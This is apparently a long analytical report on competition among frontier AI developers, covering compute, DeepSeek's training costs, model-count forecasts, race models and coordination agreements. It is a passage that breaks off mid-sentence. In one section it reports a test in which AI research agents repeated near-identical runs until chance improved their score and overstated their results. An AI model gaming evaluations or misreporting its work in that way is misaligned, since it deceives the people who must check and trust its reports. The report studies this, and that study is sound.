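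SpaceX originally rented out Colossus 1 partly because of technical trouble. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of chips. In a large training run, the chips exchange results after every batch, so slow connections or older chips delay all the others. Anthropic could avoid this problem by using the site for separate jobs, such as serving customers. It badly needed the capacity because its revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, and it had planned for only tenfold.

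xAI kept most of Colossus 2 for its own work, as Willison points out, and Epoch AI reports that it planned to expand the site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the rental did not mean that it had given up. But Grok 4.6, released in August, was 6.8 months behind the frontier by September. In August, Musk briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to 凤凰网's account of a New York Times report. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November he wanted engineers to focus more on revenue per chip than on benchmarks.

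xAI was not especially rich in compute compared with the leaders, so the usual explanation that it had the chips but not the know-how is only partly right. At the end of 2025, it had 35% as much compute as OpenAI. Assuming equal efficiency and 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, the formula predicts a lag of five months, not far from the actual 6.8.

The rental is better evidence that Anthropic could get more out of each chip. If the original payments had been for Colossus 1 alone, the price would have been $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the March contract price of $2.35. The actual price was lower because Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still have included a large premium. However, Anthropic's advantage may have come from having more customers as well as from better training methods.

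### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's history is the most popular evidence that compute matters little. In December 2024, the company released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how it arrived at this figure:

| Stage | Chip-hours on Nvidia H800s | Cost at $2 an hour |
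|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is credible for what it covers. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so C ≈ 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. To do this in 2.66 million chip-hours, each chip must perform about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is normal for a well-run job. DeepSeek needed less than two months with its 2,048 chips.

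But $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total is not what DeepSeek spent developing the model. The report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the compute used to train a reasoning model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. If the final run was 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, the full compute bill was $25 million to $58 million.

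The small figure for post-training is an especially poor guide to what a newcomer would need. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes testing four learning rates (settings for how much each training step changes the model) on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That one test took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times as many as DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. The developers could have put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, but they preferred to report how long development took, because a single dollar figure hides most of the work.

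DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier without reaching it. In September 2026, its V4 Pro model was 6.8 months behind the frontier on the ECI. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the preview of V4 Pro matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. DeepSeek's methods kept improving quickly. Its cheaper V4 Flash unexpectedly beat the April preview of V4 Pro in several independent tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

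DeepSeek's behaviour is good evidence that efficient methods weren't enough. After years of avoiding outside investors, it raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, more than 1,300 times its famous training cost. It has also been adding computing capacity, hiring chip designers and planning to at least double its staff. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to train its next model mainly on Chinese chips. That would be a hard test, because Chinese chipmakers have done well at running finished models but have struggled with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

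### Start-ups with experienced founders

Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. They had the know-how, and in September 2024 Mistral was within six months of the frontier. Two years later, it was 20.5 months behind, so it had advanced at less than half the leaders' pace. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, about a fifth of the cost of a year's work at the American leaders' scale. The most likely explanation for its falling behind is that the leaders' compute grew much faster than its own, since Mistral did not obviously lose its ability to train models.

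Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and the company raised $2 billion within months. It released Inkling-Small 17 months after its founding, as long as xAI took to release Grok-2, but in September 2026 it was 10.8 months behind the frontier. This suggests that entry has become harder since 2024, although two companies can't establish a trend, and these two had different amounts of money.

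Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It has no qualifying model on the ECI, so outsiders can't tell how far it has got.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon both own huge numbers of chips and have decades of user data, but their own models are not near the frontier. Both also tried to buy talent. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept.

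Neither Microsoft's case nor Amazon's clearly shows a company falling behind for lack of know-how. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until October 2025, and Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime. Amazon invested in Anthropic and rented it chips. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much compute either company gives its own model developers, so their researchers may have had far less than the companies own. Amazon's position is also hard to measure. None of its models scores above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, probably because Epoch AI has not tested Amazon's recent Nova models.

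### What the successful companies had in common

| Company | Compute | User data at the start | Know-how before its first frontier attempt | Earlier position | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, now the largest stock of any laboratory | None | Language models since 2018 | Alone at the frontier, September 2023 | Frontier |
| Anthropic | Rented, $433 million in 2023 | None | Founders from OpenAI | First on LMSYS, March 2024 | Frontier |
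| Google | Largest owner | Vast | Invented the Transformer | 11 ECI points below GPT-4, 2023 | Frontier |
| Meta | A tenth of the world's total | Vast | Large laboratory, late to language models | Outside the window, September 2025 | Probably frontier |
| xAI | A third of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | Posts on X | Experienced recruits | Third on LMSYS, November 2024 | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 chips for V3 | None | Efficient earlier models | Close to the leaders, December 2024 | Borderline |
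| Mistral | Small | None | Founders from Meta and Google DeepMind | Inside the window, September 2024 | 20.5 months behind in September |
| Thinking Machines | Small | None | Founders from OpenAI | Not yet founded in 2024 | 10.8 months behind in September |
| Microsoft | Among the largest owners | Vast | Small models, recruits from Inflection | Passed GPT-4's score with Phi-4, 2024 | More than a year behind |
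| Amazon | Among the largest owners | Vast | Recruits from Adept | No frontier model | No frontier model |

User data is the easiest input to rule out. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without user data from an older platform, while Microsoft and Amazon had plenty and stayed behind. No company in the table clearly fell behind for lack of ordinary training text.

Before reaching the frontier, every company that succeeded had people who had trained large models or published important work on them. Mistral and Thinking Machines also had such people and did not succeed, so know-how is necessary but not sufficient.

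Several companies with plenty of compute failed, including Meta in 2025, but compute is still hard to do without. All three companies that have led the ECI since 2024 have very large amounts of it, and the skilled start-ups with little compute have fallen behind or failed to catch up. Moonshot is the main exception. Even if distillation helped Moonshot, its success means a company can enter without matching the leaders' compute.

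Among companies with large stocks of compute, differences in compute predict the ranking poorly. Using the five American laboratories' stocks at the end of 2025, and assuming equal efficiency and 12-fold annual growth, the formula puts Google half a month behind OpenAI, Anthropic two months, Meta three and xAI five. On the ECI in September 2026, Anthropic led, OpenAI was 2.8 months behind, Google 5.9, and Meta and xAI 6.8 each, which was close to the prediction only for xAI.

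The limiting input therefore differs between two groups of outsiders. Skilled start-ups need compute and the money to pay for it. The richest technology companies have the chips but need a team that can use them well or a reason to compete with developers they already profit from.

### Companies missing from the comparison

These cases overrepresent success, because companies that reached the frontier are famous and many that failed are not. Suppose four of 20 start-ups with experienced founders reach the frontier, and none of 20 with inexperienced founders do. Someone who studies only the four successes will see that all had experienced founders and may conclude that experience is enough, although the other 16 start-ups with experienced founders failed.

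Inflection, Adept and Character.AI are examples of companies that such a study would leave out. All three had founders from leading laboratories and large investments. In 2024, the leaders of each left for a much larger company, which in Character.AI's case was Google. This strengthens the case that skilled teams run out of compute or money, though some founders may have left simply because they received a good offer.

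Hindsight is another problem, because it makes any successful company appear to have had good know-how. To reduce this bias, the table uses only what was visible beforehand, such as the founders' previous jobs, but that is a crude measure. By that measure, Microsoft had considerable know-how in 2024, so its contract with OpenAI may explain its position better than a lack of skill does.

### Talent, organisation, capital and distribution

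Talent is partly know-how, since much of what researchers know is not written down. Azoulay and colleagues compare training a model to a craft, in which experienced people develop a feel for choices that no textbook covers. They point to early genetic engineering, where the science was public but spread slowly because newcomers had to serve long apprenticeships with the pioneers. Compute also attracts talent. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work, so a company short of compute may also lose its best people.

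Good researchers still need an organisation that lets them work on the right problem. Google in 2023 is the clearest example, because it had the people and the chips but had not made large language models its priority. Organisation could also explain why xAI fell behind after a quick start. In 2026 it cut several projects and made engineers justify their chip use every week. But outsiders know little about how these companies make decisions, and almost any failure looks like bad management in hindsight.

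Access to capital explains much of the difference between xAI and Mistral, but mainly because capital buys compute. A lack of capital can't explain why Microsoft and Amazon have no frontier model.

Azoulay and colleagues make the strongest case for a different explanation. They build on the economist David Teece's idea of complementary assets, which are the things a company needs to profit from an invention, such as factories or a sales network. They argue that secrecy and patents won't keep competitors out of AI for long, but that incumbents' control of these assets will. They expect newcomers to build applications on a few large companies' models, much as developers make apps for smartphones.

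Half of that prediction has held up. Of the six frontier developers in late 2026, Google, Meta and Alibaba are old technology giants, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot are not. Distribution has not determined who can build a frontier model. Microsoft can put Copilot in front of every Windows user, but its own models are far behind, and Anthropic started with no customers. Distribution probably matters more for staying at the frontier, because revenue from customers pays for the next model. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor fits this, since it brought customers and records of their work as well as engineers.

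Compute is the most important complementary asset on Azoulay and colleagues' list, and their warning is harder to dismiss in its case. Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, and either side can cancel its SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in January and March 2027.

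## Estimating how many frontier developers there will be

Whether the number of developers will rise depends on which developers one counts. The number that have passed a fixed level, such as GPT-4's benchmark score or a training run of 10^26 FLOP, can only grow, but the number within six months of the leader can also fall. So a forecast of hundreds of models above some threshold doesn't imply that there will be even ten frontier developers.

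### Forecasts of models above a fixed amount of compute

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A program filled each size range with models until the compute for that range ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

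Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It uses investment, chip prices and training time to project that the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year. It then samples the sizes of the other models from the historical spread of sizes below the largest. The brackets in the table show 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI.

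| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

The early evidence fits these forecasts, but it is a weak test. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. Their intervals also contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but they used those years to fit the method. In April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

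Since then, the leading developers have mostly stopped publishing their training compute. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges them to publish it. The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP may be too high. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, even GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, was below that threshold.

Both forecasts count models, and one developer can train several large models a year. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model. Even so, a developer that starts two large runs a year adds eight models in four years. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of all training compute limits the number of developers. If that share is half, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it is 5%, at most 20 can. They expected the number of developers to grow, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as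 examples of newcomers. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff by then, and Mistral has since fallen far behind.

Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is more useful for counting frontier developers. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the intervals run from 6 to 35. If each developer releases two or three such models a year, there would be five to eight developers, close to the current six.

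The number of developers that pass a fixed level of capability should grow faster than the number that pass a fixed amount of compute, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and algorithms become 2.1 to 2.83 times as efficient, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 each year. A final training run that costs $1.6 billion today would then cost $30 million to $80 million in three years. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of using models at a given level of performance is also falling, faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

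### How far two companies could pull ahead in compute

For the moving frontier, what matters is how much compute the followers have relative to the leaders. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their share after t years is

s = 0.20 × (4/3)^t.

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five years. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years, so the two growth rates can't both last that long.

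A developer needs 26% to 35% of a leader's effective compute to stay within six months of that leader, which limits how many developers can keep up. If the two leaders have equal shares of compute and everyone's methods are equally efficient, the maximum number of other developers is the remaining compute divided by 26% to 35% of one leader's compute.

| Time | Share of the two leaders | Share a follower needs | Followers that fit |
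|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2.6–3.5% | 22–30 |
| After 2.5 years | 41% | 5.4–7.2% | 8–11 |
| After 5 years | 84% | 11–15% | 1 |

These are upper limits, since much of the remaining compute will go to other uses. There is enough compute today for many more frontier developers than exist, but by the early 2030s there might be enough for only three in total. A follower three times as efficient as the leaders would need a third as much compute, so after five years there would be enough for three or four such followers.

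Chinese developers would have particular trouble. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. If China's share stayed at 10%, its total compute after five years would be less than a quarter of what one leader had.

Recent growth has been more uneven than in the illustration. Going by the spending figures in Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, even OpenAI's compute grows about 3.9-fold a year, while Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity added worldwide grows only about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate too, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports a similar forecast from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, that the two will take half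 of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and control most of the world's usable compute by 2028.

### What could stop them

The supply of chips and data centres is the firmest limit on the leaders' growth. Once they have most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in compute would then require total investment in AI infrastructure, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double every year. That would be affordable only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Local opposition may slow construction sooner. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. But scarcity doesn't necessarily help followers, because the leaders have already reserved so much future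 capacity.

Capital could also run out. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A market crash in November wiped out about $3 trillion in share value, and Anthropic lowered the valuation it was seeking from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

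The two leaders' revenue suggests otherwise. It rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If it only doubled each year after that, the two companies would take in $2.9 trillion by the end of 2030, which is most of Gartner's figure for the whole industry. Their competitors are therefore more likely to run out of money. Chinese developers earn much less, and *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) reports that China's index of AI and technology shares has already fallen 40%.

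A general fall in investment would have mixed effects on the number of developers, because in the free-entry formula it reduces both the size of the market and the cost of keeping up. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals, as happened in the railway busts. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models might survive a bust and give later entrants something to build on. Both could happen, with fewer frontier developers at first and more companies able to build on their older work.

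MacCarthy and Klaus would welcome a slowdown. They think each leader spends so much on training mainly because the other does, and that both could spend less and concentrate on serving customers. The leaders would then advance more slowly, but a follower would need a larger share of the leader's effective compute to stay within six months of it. A developer six months behind has 29% of the leader's effective compute if that compute grows 12-fold a year, and 59% if only algorithms improve, at 2.8-fold a year.

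### Whether small budgets catch up

Even if the leaders keep pulling ahead in compute, the extra compute may stop making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With the scaling law they use, the gap in loss after t years is

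0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20. By year ten the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but both models are approaching the lowest possible loss, so neither can improve much more.

The small developer still isn't a frontier developer under the six-month rule. In year ten, it reaches a level the leader passed 4.8 years earlier, and that lag keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, being years behind will eventually matter very little.

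They acknowledge that the argument covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things not in that text, and most recent progress has come from such methods. The evidence from real models was also mixed. The best models that were cheap to run had been catching up with the best models overall, but comparisons by model size, a rough proxy for training compute, suggested that the gap was constant or growing.

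A follow-up from the same group limits the conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. On any bounded measure, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, it always closes in the end. On an unbounded measure P(C) whose growth eventually settles into a steady pattern, it closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that

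P(C)/log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows as a^t and the other's as b^t. Their logarithms are t log a and t log b, and the difference between these keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference, log(log b/log a), so log log C is the threshold at which the gap neither closes nor grows. Going from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP raises log log C by only 0.69. Few unbounded measures that people care about are likely to grow more slowly.

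Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can with a tolerable risk of failure. If a task of n steps succeeds only when every step does, and each step fails with probability ε, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. The table applies this formula to both engineers.

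| Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Suppose the leader's model always makes a tenth as many errors as the follower's. When the follower's error rate is 1%, the first engineer gains 8.6 percentage points by choosing the leader. When that rate falls to 0.1%, the gain is 0.9 points, and the cheaper model is probably the better buy. For the second engineer, the same fall increases the leader's advantage from 624 steps to 6,238.

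Some ordinary business work already seems to benefit little from more capable models. MacCarthy and Klaus report that spending on Claude Fable 5 levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from Anthropic's tools, and that companies are moving some work to open-weight models. Long research projects and competition against other capable AI systems seem to keep benefiting as models improve. A developer could therefore be years behind the leaders and still have a good business, but a government or laboratory that needs the longest tasks done can choose only among the leaders.

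The theorem is also about the very long run, so it is a poor guide to the number of developers in 2028. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap can widen for years before it closes, and that the leaders may keep some of their methods secret.

### AI that does AI research

Automated research could make compute more decisive. Some companies have plenty of chips but currently lack the know-how to develop frontier models. If AI agents could do the work of experienced researchers, Microsoft or Amazon could run agents instead of having to hire a team. But the leaders would have the best agents first, and could run more of them. Skilled start-ups would lose their main advantage, and an early lead in chips would be much harder to overcome.

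*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes a test in which AI agents could not yet do this. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new post-training method, without internet access. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye excluded out-of-scope improvements and allowed for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

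Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Someone therefore had to check everything, which reduces the value of having many agents. Having the idea wasn't enough either, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper and still did not fully match it.

The test covers a single invention. 3,000 GPU-hours cost only about $7,000 at the March contract price, and the leaders can give their agents far more. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, although it notes that agents now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so any single test could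 soon be out of date.

AI already helps human researchers, which could widen the gap before full automation does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

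If one developer did all its work on algorithms 1.8 times as fast and its rivals got no speed-up, a rival with equal compute would fall six months behind after just over two years. The real effect should be smaller, because large experiments take time however quickly people write the code, and because rivals can buy access to most of the leaders' models. The effect would be strongest if the leaders kept their best research agents to themselves.

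### Four scenarios for the end of 2028

The ranges and probabilities in this table are the author's estimates. The last column counts developers whose best model will have passed the December 2026 frontier.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Probability | Frontier developers | Past the 2026 frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present pattern continues | The leaders' compute grows about fourfold a year, the best followers nearly keep pace, and methods spread within months | 45% | 4–8 | 12–18 |
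| Two leaders pull away | OpenAI and Anthropic get most of the world's compute and keep their best research agents private | 25% | 2–4 | 8–14 |
| Investment falls | Several followers lose their funding or merge, and the leaders train less | 20% | 3–6 | 7–12 |
| Methods and chips spread faster | The leaders' growth slows, chips become easier to get, and strong open-weight models keep appearing | 10% | 8–14 | 15–30 |

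The first scenario is the most likely because the count on the ECI was five in each of the last three Septembers, even though costs grew enormously. The slowest of the 13 developers listed in September 2026 was 20.5 months behind, so if lags also stay the same, all 13 will have passed today's frontier by the end of 2028.

The second scenario gets a 25% probability because compute is already moving in that direction, but it requires the leaders to stop their methods from spreading, which they have not managed so far. The fourth is the least likely because the leaders would have to slow down while their followers could still raise money. Weighting the midpoint of each scenario's range by that scenario's probability gives an average of five to six frontier developers, about as many as now.

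The two leaders' share of new compute is the best early sign of which scenario is under way. If that share is still well below half at the end of 2027, Patel's forecast will have been wrong and the second scenario will be much less likely.

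## Judging whether the developers could coordinate

If there are still about six frontier developers at the end of 2028, an agreement among them would need few signatures. But each developer would gain by moving faster than the others, and companies just behind the frontier could catch up while the signatories held back. How long an agreement could last therefore depends on the number of developers and on how quickly the followers can advance on their own.

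### How the number of teams affects safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that spends less on safety can move ahead of its rivals, which then cut their own spending to keep up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this problem in which the number of competitors can vary.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When µ is large, the winner depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

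Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. The cost is only ε/n, because the extra danger comes from its own AI only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at 1 if this is greater than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

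The table uses the model's formulas to give the probability of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, six teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 76% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 72% | 9.7% | 25% |

More teams reduce the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against five rivals than against one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a two-player race, also links unsafe choices to being behind. But with ten teams, even the strongest teams cut safety, and the risk rises to 17%.

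Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. When µ is 1 and everyone's capability is public, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk with two teams from 42% to 67%, almost as much as adding four more teams would.

Frontier developers can test one another's released models but know less about unreleased ones, so their situation is somewhere between the last two rows. The theoretical model is also simpler than the real industry, because it has a single race with one winner.

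### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

P = e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, the state that cuts safety wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 65% of the time when m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety.

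States that learn they are far apart from their rivals compete less, while states that learn they are close may take large risks to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Their historical cases show that secrecy can also do harm. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly because it thought it was behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

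They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each side's own precautions then protect it less, so each side takes fewer. This applies to AI because developers that come second still release their models.

A lead in the AI race has not been very decisive so far. GPT-4's long lead did not keep competitors out, and the leader has changed often since. Openness about capabilities should therefore reduce the danger for now. If self-improving AI made a small lead permanent, the same openness could encourage closely matched developers to take more risks.

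### Whether companies would slow down by themselves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that choose how fast to work instead of how much safety to sacrifice. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the industry's total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over time) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each laboratory takes into account only 1/N of the hazard it adds. The second term grows with N because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from.

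| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month of delay | Share of compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the percentages, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three laboratories would use half their compute for research. The model also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't raise the total hazard unless the laboratories speed up. When Gan gave each laboratory a fixed hazard of its own, the total risk still rose with every laboratory added, up to five, the largest number tested.

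In this model, restraint by one laboratory achieves little. If one of three laboratories almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The risk falls to 6% if a common rule makes all three almost stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. If profits grow at a rate of α − β when both firms race, and safety research advances at a fraction g of racing speed, then keeping pace with safety lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but removes the hazard. For example, if racing would raise profits by 20% a year and g is one half, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety when the hazard from racing exceeds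 10% a year.

Each firm may still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low and only pacing is stable when it is high, while either can last in between. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms care only about their own profits, so even a hazard the public would find unacceptable may be too low to slow them down.

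### How compute affects the time a leader has

The number of developers doesn't determine how long a leader could safely stop. That also depends on whether its followers advance mainly by copying or through their own research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this with a leading country and a follower. The follower's monthly progress is

a + δG,

where a is its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. The follower's own research continues, and it catches up after

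T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace before that, the leader's original lead was G/(a + δG) months. The ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is therefore

(1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u.

| u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Time a six-month lead lasts after the leader stops |
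|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0% | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 8 months |
| 4 | 80% | 12 months |
| 16 | 94% | 18 months |

Two followers can both be six months behind the leader but take very different amounts of time to catch up if it pauses. A follower that is short of chips relies more on copying, so it slows down as it approaches the leader, while one with plenty of chips can keep advancing. Leaders can therefore pause for longer if a lack of compute is holding followers back.

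### How long an agreement could last

Gan then considers an agreement in which both countries stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, but if the other country detects it in time, it restarts its own program and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

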